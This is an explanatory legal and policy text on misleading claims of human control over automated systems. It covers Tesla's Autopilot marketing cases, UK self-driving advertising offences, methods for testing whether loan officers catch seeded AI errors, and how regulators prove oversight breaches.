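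Since January 2023, section 24011.5 of California's Vehicle Code has prohibited manufacturers and dealers from naming or describing a partial automation feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to believe that the car can drive itself, or that the feature does something it does not. Because the test is what a reasonable person would believe, the state does not have to find a buyer who was actually misled. Manufacturers and dealers must also give each buyer a distinct notice of the feature's name, functions and limits. This duty is separate from the rule on names, so an accurate notice does not excuse a misleading name.

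The state's case against Tesla began in 2022, before this statute took effect, under California's general ban on misleading advertising by car makers and dealers. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to Tesla's statement on its website that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla also stated there that the features needed active supervision, but the DMV argued that this disclaimer contradicted the claims and did not stop them from being misleading.

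Tesla responded that the DMV had known about the two names since 2014 and 2016, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). This argument has some merit regarding the penalty, since a company may reasonably take years of official silence as a sign that its conduct is acceptable. But the DMV's knowledge doesn't change what the names led customers to believe.

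After a five-day hearing, an administrative law judge found both names misleading. The judge wrote that Tesla's naming "follows a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" and proposed a 30-day suspension of the company's licences to make and sell cars in the state. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) reports that the department adopted the findings on 16 December 2025 but gave Tesla time to change its marketing before any suspension of sales.

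Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in California and had already added the word "Supervised" to "Full Self-Driving". The California DMV accepted these changes in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (17 February 2026), so Tesla did not have to stop sales.

"Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" is an odd compromise, because "Supervised" contradicts much of what "Full Self-Driving" implies. Buyers can learn from the name that somebody must watch, but not how closely, or that this person may have only a second or two to react. NHTSA's remark about the nine FSD drivers suggests that a qualifier in the name may not be enough, although some of those crashes may have happened before Tesla added it.

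A company's other statements can also undermine a carefully chosen product name. According to Transport Topics, an NHTSA official told Tesla in May 2024 that seven of its posts on X, which showed disengaged drivers using FSD, conflicted with its message that drivers must stay in control. In 2025 Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, raised a similar conflict between Tesla's manuals, which told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and its public statements, which promised an update that would "reduce the need for driver attention". She was also concerned about a function that appeared to encourage drowsy drivers to turn on FSD.

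### The marketing offences in the UK

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes some misleading marketing a crime. The two marketing offences apply to businesses that address users or potential users of road vehicles.

Section 78 reserves certain words for vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving. Ministers choose the words by regulation. They had not specified any until July 2026, so the offence had no effect, as Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026) explains. The regulations take effect on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. A seller who uses one of the words for an ordinary Level 2 car in December 2026 does not commit this offence.

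Connected Automated Driving's *New regulation to protect terms used to describe self-driving vehicles* (2026) lists "self-driving", "driverless", "autonomous" and "automated driving" among the reserved terms. Such a list is easy to enforce because a prosecutor only has to find a listed term in an advertisement for a vehicle that may not be described that way. "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", the name California accepted, contains one of these terms. Tesla would have a defence if it did not intend the name to convey the restricted meaning and nobody could reasonably take it that way, but the phrase's ordinary meaning makes that defence difficult.

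A list of reserved terms is also easy to get round, so section 79 covers any communication likely to confuse people about whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, whatever words or pictures the seller uses. A video of a driver asleep at the wheel might breach it without using a reserved term. Anyone who only passes on another firm's advertisement has a defence under the Act if they had no reason to suspect an offence. Parliament did not bring Part 4, which contains both offences, into force when it passed the Act, and the 2026 regulations were made under section 78. A lawyer who wants to rely on section 79 would first need to check whether an order has brought it into force.

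Once in force, the offences can be committed "anywhere in the world", so a post from Texas aimed at British drivers could be an offence. The government can also ask a court for an injunction when it thinks an offence is likely, which could stop a campaign before it leads to a crash.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and injured him.

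Angulo and Benavides' family sued Tesla in federal court in Miami. Their two main theories at trial were design defect and failure to warn. They argued that Autopilot worked on a road Tesla had not designed it for and did too little to keep the driver's attention, and that Tesla did not adequately warn drivers of Autopilot's limits and dangers. The jury also heard evidence about what Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had promised. But Judge Beth Bloom had dismissed a separate claim of negligent misrepresentation before the trial, so the verdict is not a ruling that Tesla's advertising was false.

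Tesla argued that McGee caused the crash. It had told drivers to stay attentive, and the steering wheel and brake were within his reach. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control and kept it from braking. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* quotes a statement in which the company accused the plaintiffs of blaming the car when the driver had "admitted and accepted responsibility" from the first day.

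McGee accepted blame, but he also testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to brake for an obstacle. NHTSA later criticised that expectation. He may also have come to this explanation only after the crash, so his testimony is better evidence alongside the agency's crash data than alone.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. It put total compensation at $129 million, about $42.6 million of it Tesla's share, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla asked Judge Bloom to set the verdict aside, but she refused in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supported" it, as Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports.

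Tesla's defence partly succeeded. The jury held the driver mainly responsible, which is hard to dispute because he was looking for a phone with his foot on the accelerator. But it did not accept that a working brake and an instruction to pay attention relieved Tesla of all responsibility. Dividing the blame between the driver and the designer is fairer than the moral crumple zone that Elish describes.

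Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber, a business group that supports Tesla, argues that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not industry standard. NHTSA's comparison weakens this argument, because the agency found Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining a capable system with weak attention checks. But the agency tested other makers' cars from 2021 onwards, and the Model S in this case dates from 2019.

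The punitive damages may be more vulnerable. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, and notes that the jury blamed the driver more. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court applied that limit to Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive award would fall to about $128 million and the finding of responsibility would stand.

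### A test for claims of control

Three questions from these cases can be put to any product that supposedly leaves a person in control.

1. What would a reasonable person believe after reading the name and the advertising? A disclaimer counts only if people are likely to see it and it fits with the main message.
2. What does the interface show when the person needs to act? It should indicate that something may be wrong, and which tasks are now theirs.
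3. What can the person do in the time available? They need enough time to notice the problem, judge it and act, starting from the state of attention in which the product normally leaves them.

A claim of control is misleading if a reasonable person would expect more control than the interface and the available time allow. Tesla is right that drivers could always take over using the pedals and the wheel, but it assumes an alert driver. A driver who has had nothing to do for 20 minutes reacts more slowly and so needs more time to take over.

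This test makes a maker responsible for users who ignore clear instructions only where the maker could foresee the behaviour and had reasonable means of reducing it. A driver who deliberately defeats a good monitoring system does not make the maker's claim false. But if thousands of ordinary drivers stop paying attention while meeting every requirement the system enforces, the maker has promised a kind of supervision that its product does not produce.

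### The loan tool's brochure

Tesla's product names exaggerated what the car could do without the driver, much as the vendor's promise that "humans stay in control" exaggerates what the officer can do about the tool's decisions. Both lead someone to relax because they believe something else will catch the errors. At the bank, that person is more likely to be the manager who bought the tool and sees no need for further checks than the officer, who knows the button doesn't work.

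| Question | Tesla's Autopilot before the recall | The bank's loan tool |
|---|---|---|
| What do the name and advertising imply? | The car needs little help from the driver | A person can decide each case |
| What does the interface show? | Prompts that an inattentive driver can satisfy | A proposal, with no sign that the score is doubtful |
| What can the person do in time? | Take over, if already watching | Delay a refusal, but not change it |

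The bank's case is simpler than the driver-assistance cases because there is no dispute that its button doesn't work, whereas experts can disagree about how quickly a distracted driver could have braked.

The driving statutes do not cover loan software, so a lawyer would need a general rule on misleading advertising. In the EU, a 2006 directive protects businesses from advertising that is likely to deceive them and affect what they buy. If the bank repeats the promise to applicants, the rules on unfair practices towards consumers apply to the bank itself. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a claim that would mislead reasonable customers about something important to their decision.

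The vendor has two plausible defences. It could call the phrase a slogan too vague to be true or false. That might work for "lending with a human touch", but anyone can check at the screen whether a person can change a decision. The vendor could also point out that its customer is a bank, which has the resources to test software before buying it. This defence is stronger, particularly if the bank's staff tried the button during a demonstration and bought the tool anyway, but it fails if the button worked in the demonstration version.

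A line on page 84 of the manual stating that officers can only confirm decisions would probably not stop the brochure from being found misleading. Tesla's names for its driver-assistance features were found misleading in California despite its accurate disclaimers, and a bank's purchasing manager is more likely to read the brochure than that page of the manual.

The vendor might try a correction like "Supervised", such as "an officer confirms every decision". This is literally true, but most readers would assume that the officer can also decline to confirm. An honest sentence for the present screen would be "Officers can delay a refusal but cannot change it", but the vendor would not want to print that. The vendor would do better to repair the button and promise that officers can change any proposal before the letter goes out.

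The vendor can keep that narrower promise because it controls the button. The bank sets the officers' workload, so the vendor cannot promise that they will have time to use the button. If the vendor advertises both that its tool lets each officer clear 120 files a day and that officers carefully review every file, the first claim is evidence against the second.

Marketing staff should also compare the brochure with the product after each update. When the vendor removed the low-confidence warning, the brochure's promise of human control became less accurate, even though its wording stayed the same.

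## Testing whether people can and do override the system

Suppose the loan tool's vendor connects the "Change decision" button but moves it into a menu labelled "More actions". Officers can now turn a wrong refusal into a loan, but the vendor's manual and the bank's policies can't show whether they do. To find out, someone has to show officers wrong outputs and count how many they correct.

### Checklists and empirical tests

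In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare two ways of checking whether a firm meets the AI Act's oversight rules. A checklist turns the rules into items for an auditor to tick, such as whether the system has a stop button and whether overseers have had adequate training. In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers measure whether the overseers detect and correct bad outputs.

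A checklist is cheap, and would have exposed the dead button in a minute. Now that the button works, though, the bank could pass the checklist and fail the test:

| Checklist item | The bank's evidence | What a test might find |
|---|---|---|
| Officers can change a decision | A working button | Many officers never open the menu |
| Officers know about automation bias | Signed training forms | They confirm three in four wrong refusals |
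| Officers have authority to override | A job description | Each override lowers their productivity score |

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 requires effective oversight, a provider must assess whether its efforts to make overseers aware of automation bias have worked.

Empirical tests cost more than checklists and require people who know how to run user studies. Results from one workplace may not hold in another, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the tests. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for example by adding a test when a checklist gives unclear results. That would save money, but it would miss a bank that clearly passes the checklist even though its officers overlook most errors. The potential harm is a better reason to test, so a tool that can wrongly deny people credit should be tested even if it passes the checklist.

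A small lender could run a test in an afternoon that is large enough to find a gross failure. If officers see 20 wrong refusals and correct none, they probably catch fewer than 17 per cent of such errors overall (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval).

The tester should write down beforehand what result would count as a failure. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, a firm can defend almost any arrangement as the best possible one in hindsight. The AI Act sets no minimum share of wrong decisions that reviewers must catch, so the bank has to choose a figure and justify it by the number of wrong decisions that would remain.

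### The test in order

The cheap steps come first, since nobody needs to plant errors to discover that a button is dead.

1. Inspect the control. Log in with an ordinary officer's account and look for the button without the manual. Check that it appears on every type of file, including joint applications, and on the smallest screen that officers use.
2. Time the path from doubt to changed outcome. Start the clock when an officer first suspects an error and stop it when the new decision takes effect, including any wait for a supervisor. Time a confirmation of the same file too. Record the slowest cases as well as the average, because an override that sometimes waits until Monday may come after the letter has gone out.
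3. Check permissions and penalties. Try the override from the accounts of new and temporary staff, then read the targets that determine officers' pay and promotion. An officer who spends 15 minutes on an override instead of the usual four completes nearly three fewer files that day. If pay depends on files completed, the bank is fining its officers for disagreeing, even if no policy mentions a penalty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding carry no career cost under such targets.
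4. Insert seeded errors among files that the tool got right. Count the errors that officers correct and the correct outputs that they spoil.
5. Confirm that the override changes the real outcome. Besides following a test file through to the letter and the payment, trace a sample of past overrides to the applicants' accounts. Look for surviving copies of the old refusal, such as a flag that lowers the applicant's score next time.
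6. Repeat after each update. New wording on a button may need only the first two steps, but a new model, layout or threshold calls for fresh seeded errors, since officers will recognise the old ones. New staff or stricter targets can also undo a good result without anyone touching the software.

### Seeding 200 errors in the loan tool

The bank's test team could use the forced-error mode that AESIA recommends to produce wrong outputs, but it also needs applications for which it knows the right answer. Repayment records don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid. The team can instead use applications that two experienced lenders have separately judged sound, and make the tool misread the income and propose a refusal.

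An officer catches a seeded error by changing the refusal to a loan within normal working time. Leaving the file open does not count.

With the button in the "More actions" menu, officers catch 50 of 200 seeded errors, or 25 per cent. The usual approximation for a 95 per cent interval is

catch rate ± 1.96 × √(catch rate × (1 − catch rate) / number of errors)

which gives 0.25 ± 0.06, or about 19–31 per cent. The vendor then puts the button on the first screen, and a second group of officers catches 110 of another 200 errors, or 55 per cent. The gain is 30 percentage points. Its interval combines the uncertainty in both rates:

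0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 200 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 200) = 0.30 ± 0.09

The true gain is therefore likely between about 21 and 39 points. If the bank makes 10,000 decisions a month and the tool gets 4 per cent of them wrong, there are 400 errors to catch.

| | Button in the menu | Button on the first screen |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors caught | 50 of 200 | 110 of 200 |
| Catch rate (95 per cent interval) | 25% (19–31%) | 55% (48–62%) |
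| Uncaught errors a month, out of 400 | 300 | 180 |

In this invented example, moving one button would prevent about 120 wrong decisions a month, or between 83 and 157 across the interval for the gain. These figures depend on several assumptions, any of which could fail in a real bank.

The test team must assign officers and files to the two screens at random. If the new screen went to volunteers or to the best-run branch, the gain might be due to the officers rather than the button.

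The intervals are also calculated as if each file were independent. In practice, 20 officers might see 10 seeded errors each, and a careless officer will miss several. If results within one officer's files have a correlation of 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, and the interval for the gain widens to about 17–43 points, which is still a clear improvement. With only three officers on each screen, the interval would be about 5–55 points at best, which is too wide to be useful for planning.

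Errors planted to test reviewers should resemble the tool's real ones, because some kinds are much easier to spot than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions tables. Participants corrected 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31 per cent of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules. A bank that planted only obvious typing errors would overestimate how well its reviewers catch mistakes, so it should include cases that require lending knowledge, such as a one-off expense that the tool treats as a permanent loss.

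The errors should also be rare. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Officers who find an error in every second test file will therefore be more alert than they are at work. Keeping to the real rate of 4 per cent takes 5,000 files for each screen, or about two days' work for 20 officers. A bank that can't spare the time can put errors in a larger share of the files, but should then report its catch rate as an overestimate. Officers who know they are being tested may also do better than usual.

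Finally, the calculation counts only the errors that officers catch. Suppose they wrongly override 1 per cent of correct outputs when the button is in the menu and 2 per cent when it is on the first screen. With 9,600 correct outputs a month, moving the button to the first screen adds 96 wrong decisions and reduces the monthly improvement from 120 to 24. Laux and Ruschemeier see a similar risk in the AI Act. Because the Act names only automation bias, providers may have an incentive to design systems whose overseers correct too much.

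The catch rate does not show why officers missed the other errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists conditions that help to sort the misses, including whether the overseer noticed the relevant information, interpreted it correctly and could act on it. The test team can ask officers about missed files soon after the session. A better screen would help officers who never saw the tax return, and a shorter queue would help those who saw the mistake but had no time to correct it.

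### Effort, attitudes and explanations

Moving the button to the first screen reduces the effort of disagreeing. Beck and colleagues tested the effect of effort by asking half of their participants only to mark a wrong figure as incorrect and the other half also to enter the right one. The extra task led people to make fewer corrections. They missed more of the AI's errors but also wrongly rejected fewer of its correct answers, so accuracy was similar, at 68 per cent with the extra task and 66 per cent without it. The difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics.

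Beck and colleagues emphasise the missed errors, but the result also gives some support to a bank that wants reasons for each override. A short form may prevent careless changes as well as good ones, so its value depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A bank loses little by reconsidering a sound refusal, while an applicant may lose a home to a wrong one. The experiment cannot measure that trade-off because its participants were checking emissions figures for a small fee.

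Participants with a favourable view of AI overlooked more errors than sceptics did. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference, although it may have been too small to matter. The result on attitudes gives the bank another reason to choose test officers at random. If enthusiasts volunteer to test the new tool, they may be the least likely to notice its mistakes.

Review times alone would not have shown who was checking well. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on correct ones. Time stamps can show that a review was too short to be genuine, as with the Cigna doctors, but a reviewer can spend a minute on a file and still miss an error.

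Evidence on first impressions conflicts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research showing that people's early interactions with a system strongly shape their later behaviour. Beck and colleagues found no such effect when they varied whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. Their short online task is weak evidence of how officers would behave after three months of watching a tool get nearly everything right, so the bank should also test officers who have used the tool for a while.

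The Joint Research Centre's experiment with recruiters and lenders, mentioned earlier, suggests that people don't always accept what a machine proposes. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed addition task and decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

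The researchers randomly assigned participants to no AI, a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. Without AI, participants tended to prefer women. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

Yet participants often ignored the AI's advice. Even when it gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues see this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. But participants rejected the advice partly to suit their own preferences, and the AI's discrimination still affected their choices, so a high override rate would have given a false impression of protection against it.

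The experiment simplified lending. Participants saw six characteristics instead of a full file, and many doubted that the AI could grade an interview. But the researchers had told them that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, a clearer warning than most loan officers get.

Participants also saw an explanation that graded each characteristic, including gender, but it did not protect women from the generic AI's influence. Gaube and colleagues conclude from a wider body of research that explanations do not guarantee meaningful understanding or reliable intervention. The loan tool's vendor should therefore test an explanation the same way as a new button, by showing it to a random half of the officers and comparing the two groups' catches and mistakes.

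In later interviews, participants asked for more guidance on when to override and complained that they got no feedback on whether their own or the AI's decisions had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Seeded errors are one way to produce that data, because the bank already knows the right answer.

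### Whether judges' overrides improve decisions

Experiments with planted errors show whether people can correct a mistake, but not whether their overrides improve decisions over months of ordinary work. The best field evidence comes from American bail judges, who decide whether defendants stay free until trial. In many courts an algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing or commit a new crime, and recommends release or detention.

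Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

Nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate this by comparing stricter and more lenient judges. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge would not look worse merely for releasing more people.

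Overrides raised misconduct before trial by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges did no better than chance.

The strong and weak judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants, so their override rates would not have distinguished them. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the strong judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and a defendant's finances, while the weak judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weak judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing about a different defendant's violent arrest, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

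These results come from one city and measure success only by misconduct, which is reasonable here because the law required judges to consider nothing else. A loan officer may be more likely than the average judge to improve on the tool's decisions, since a tax return can prove that the tool misread an income. But an officer who overrides the tool because of a feeling about an applicant's character may do as badly as the weak judges.

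A small seeding test cannot identify the best 10 per cent of the bank's officers, so the bank could not use it to restrict overrides to them. An officer who catches four errors out of 10 could have a true catch rate anywhere between 12 and 74 per cent. The bank would need far more cases for each officer, and until it has them it would do better to teach all its officers what useful evidence looks like.

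A recommendation can also influence a decision by making one choice safer for the person deciding. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations for leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright finds this consistent with recommendations changing how risky certain decisions are for the judge. A judge who releases someone against the algorithm's advice has more to fear if the release goes wrong than one who followed the advice. A loan officer who approves an applicant against the tool's advice is in the same position, so step 3 of the test covers penalties.

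Randomised trials can separate such effects from differences between cases. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, calls a study of bail hearings the first field trial of this kind. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes the trial, which compares judges' decisions with and without a risk score in Dane County, Wisconsin. A bank could copy this design by hiding the tool's proposal on a random sample of files. If officers decide those files better than the others, the proposal is worsening their decisions.

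Evidence from recruiting is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares shortlists on a measure of gender fairness. The AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699, while those reviewed by recruiters scored 0.791. Recruiters who searched entirely by hand reached 0.813, and those who reviewed the recommendations before searching scored higher. Recruiters may have been aiming for a diverse list, and they could look for further candidates. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could only choose one applicant from each pair, so being able to add candidates may matter as much as being able to reject them.

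### Green's objection to oversight rules

If most overseers add little, laws that require them may do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) observes that many policies permit governments to use algorithms on the condition that people oversee them. If people cannot do this as the policies intend, the rules reduce scrutiny of the algorithms without fixing the algorithms' flaws. Green writes about public bodies, but the bank faces the same danger. A risk committee that reads "an officer reviews every refusal" may not ask why the tool gets 4 per cent of its decisions wrong.

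The bail study supports the first half of this argument, since most judges' overrides made outcomes worse. For the second half, Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an experiment in which adding a human made people more willing to use automated decision-making but reduced its accuracy. This is close to Green's concern that a human presence makes a system more acceptable without making it better.

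Gaube and colleagues, who include psychologists, lawyers and computer scientists, accept much of this, acknowledging that oversight can fail easily, may sometimes be beyond human ability, and can create an illusion of control. They propose designing oversight with trained people, suitable information, enough time and several layers. For example, a radiologist might correct one report while a developer watches for a decline in the system's accuracy across thousands.

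They also offer a template for documenting who monitors what. When they applied it to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the monitoring to the other. However, a completed template does not show that anyone catches more errors.

Better interface design can make oversight work more bearable. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with students. The tutors found the work repetitive, but a filter that let them choose which conversations to review made it more stimulating. They also valued a feature for sharing cases with colleagues.

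The tutors remained unsure whether their feedback changed anything, and no redesign of the screen fixed this. The lecturer used their feedback to update the assistant only once. Faas and colleagues conclude that the missing link between an intervention and its effect is a problem with the oversight itself. Because the study had only eight tutors and did not count missed errors, it cannot show that happier overseers are more accurate. It does suggest telling loan officers what happened to the applicants whose refusals they overturned, and whether the vendor fixed the fault.

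The replies to Green establish only that oversight can help when an organisation designs and staffs it well. A law that accepts the mere presence of an overseer depends on the stronger claim that oversight helps by default. An organisation should therefore get credit for human oversight only to the extent that tests show it working.

A good test result does not make up for an inaccurate tool. With the button on the first screen, officers at the bank still miss 180 errors a month. If the vendor instead left the button in the menu and halved the tool's error rate to 2 per cent, officers would miss 150 of the 200 remaining errors, assuming the menu button's catch rate stayed the same. Moving the button and halving the error rate would reduce the missed errors to 90. The bank would have to test again, though, because people check reliable automation less carefully and the catch rate might fall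 as the tool improved.

If officers still miss most errors after the bank has improved the screen, the training and the workload, the bank should give the tool a smaller role. It could use the tool only to propose approvals, and have officers decide the other files before they see the tool's score. Refusals would take longer, and the bank would have to pay for the extra time.

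## Proving a breach and working out the penalty

To prove a breach, an investigator has to reconstruct what the screen let the loan officer do on the day of a particular refusal, who set it up that way and, under some laws, why. A test in which loan officers miss most of the planted errors shows that the bank's oversight is weak, but not who made it weak or whether anyone broke a law.

### Reconstructing the screen

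A vendor can replace a web-based screen overnight, so the investigator should first make a record of it. They should film an officer trying to change a decision, note the version number, and ask the vendor and the bank in writing to keep their old releases, settings and logs.

Suppose a manager at the bank switched off a working button, and the investigator finds these records:

| Record | What it contains | What else could explain it |
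|---|---|---|
| Version history | The release of 3 March removed the low-confidence warning | Officers had learned to ignore the warning |
| Permission settings | An administrator's account turned off "Change decision" on 14 October | Someone was fixing a fault and forgot to turn it back on |
| Override log | Officers changed 2 per cent of proposals in September and none in November | The log stopped recording changes |
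| The vendor's design test | Six of 10 testers could not find the override | The vendor improved the layout before release |
| Internal message | On 13 October a manager complained that overrides were slowing the queue | The manager was asking for more staff |
| Staff targets | Officers must complete 120 files a day | Nobody enforces the target |

Each record could have an innocent explanation, but the dates make some of those explanations less likely. A complaint about overrides on 13 October and a disabled button on 14 October are much more persuasive together than either is alone. But the settings identify only an account, and several administrators may share its password.

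The override log is useful only if it covers enough files. If officers normally change 2 per cent of proposals, a branch that handles 50 files a month has a 36 per cent chance (0.98 to the power of 50) of recording no overrides in a given month. With 200 files, the chance is below 2 per cent.

Logs also tend to miss failed attempts to change decisions, because a greyed-out button in a web browser normally registers no clicks. Officers' emails to the help desk may show that they tried and couldn't.

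Investigators should ask for logs early. The AI Act will require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, and other laws may require longer. A bank keeps its logs as part of its records under financial services law.

### Proof of effect and proof of intent

Most of the laws on human control do not require proof of a bad motive, although a bad motive can increase the penalty.

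| Law | What an authority must show | Whether intent matters |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam's ban | Someone obstructed, disabled or falsified a protected mechanism | The ban does not mention it |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People cannot oversee the system effectively | Only for the size of the fine |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | A manipulative or deceptive technique led to a decision that caused or was likely to cause significant harm | An aim of distorting behaviour can take the place of a distorting effect |
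| GDPR, Article 22 | The bank made a solely automated decision without a valid ground or the required safeguards | A fine requires intent or negligence |
| Proposed Digital Fairness Act | The trader breached a specific duty, such as letting consumers change an agent's settings | Not for the breach |

In its *Deutsche Wohnen* ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that an authority may fine a company under the GDPR only for an intentional or negligent breach. The authority does not have to show that management knew about the breach. A bank that disabled the button its officers use to override automated decisions would find it hard to deny negligence.

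According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, any breach of the Digital Fairness Act's chapter on digital fairness would automatically count as unfair. An authority would not have to prove that a hidden override switch changed what anyone bought. Experiments on the switch would still help show how much harm it did.

Intent is much harder to prove against an individual, even with frank internal messages. In 2016 Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot for Boeing's 737 MAX, told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)" about MCAS. Prosecutors charged him with fraud, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022. The remark sounds like a confession, but the word "unknowingly" supports the defence that Boeing's engineers had not told him about changes to MCAS. Boeing had settled a charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States in January 2021.

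A manager who writes "switch it off" may mean the button, the warning or something unrelated, so an investigator should look at the messages around the remark and at what people did next.

### Who can act, and who answers

Under the AI Act, national market surveillance authorities can investigate breaches and impose fines. For a bank's loan tool, the authority will normally be the financial supervisor. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the authority, including a loan officer. EU whistleblower rules protect loan officers who do so from retaliation. The Act does not give refused applicants a right to damages. Consumer organisations can bring collective actions over breaches of the Act or the GDPR that harm consumers.

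Applicants have stronger rights under the GDPR. They can complain to a data protection authority, go to court, or do both, and can claim compensation if they prove that the breach caused them damage. An applicant wrongly refused an €8,000 loan might borrow the money elsewhere for three years at 12 per cent interest instead of 7 per cent, paying about €670 more. Few people would sue over that amount, but 5,000 such applicants would together lose more than €3 million, so a collective action makes more sense.

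A rival vendor that built a working override could also sue, challenging the brochure under national law on misleading advertising. In *Lindenapotheke* (October 2024), the Court of Justice ruled that member states may let competitors sue over GDPR breaches as unfair commercial practices. A rival has the money and technical knowledge to bring such a case, though it may be less concerned with what happens to the refused applicants.

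California's SB 947 leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The law professor Robin Feldman, quoted in SmarterArticles, summarizes this as "workers can't sue". A dismissed worker can still bring a claim under other laws, such as those against discrimination.

Whoever controlled the faulty part is usually liable for a breach. For example, a vendor is liable if its override button never worked, while a bank is liable if it disabled a working one. The AI Act's fines for oversight failures apply to providers, deployers and other businesses in the supply chain, so they don't apply to a bank officer who misses an error. Vietnam's ban also covers individuals, so a manager who ordered the button disabled could be penalised.

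Vietnam goes further on compensation. Under Article 29 of the National Assembly's law, the deployer of a high-risk system must compensate people it harms even if everyone followed the rules, unless the victim caused the damage entirely and intentionally or it resulted from force majeure or an emergency. The deployer can then recover the money from the vendor only if the two have agreed to this. A bank in Hanoi should therefore negotiate a reimbursement clause before it buys the tool.

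### Access to the other side's records

The bank and the vendor hold nearly all the evidence. Vietnam addresses this through inspections that require firms to hand over technical files, trace logs, training data and other information needed to find the cause of a violation or decide who was responsible. The authorities must publish their conclusions and any administrative sanctions, which could help applicants who were not involved in the inspection.

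In the EU, an applicant can start with the GDPR's right of access. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a woman was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests involved.

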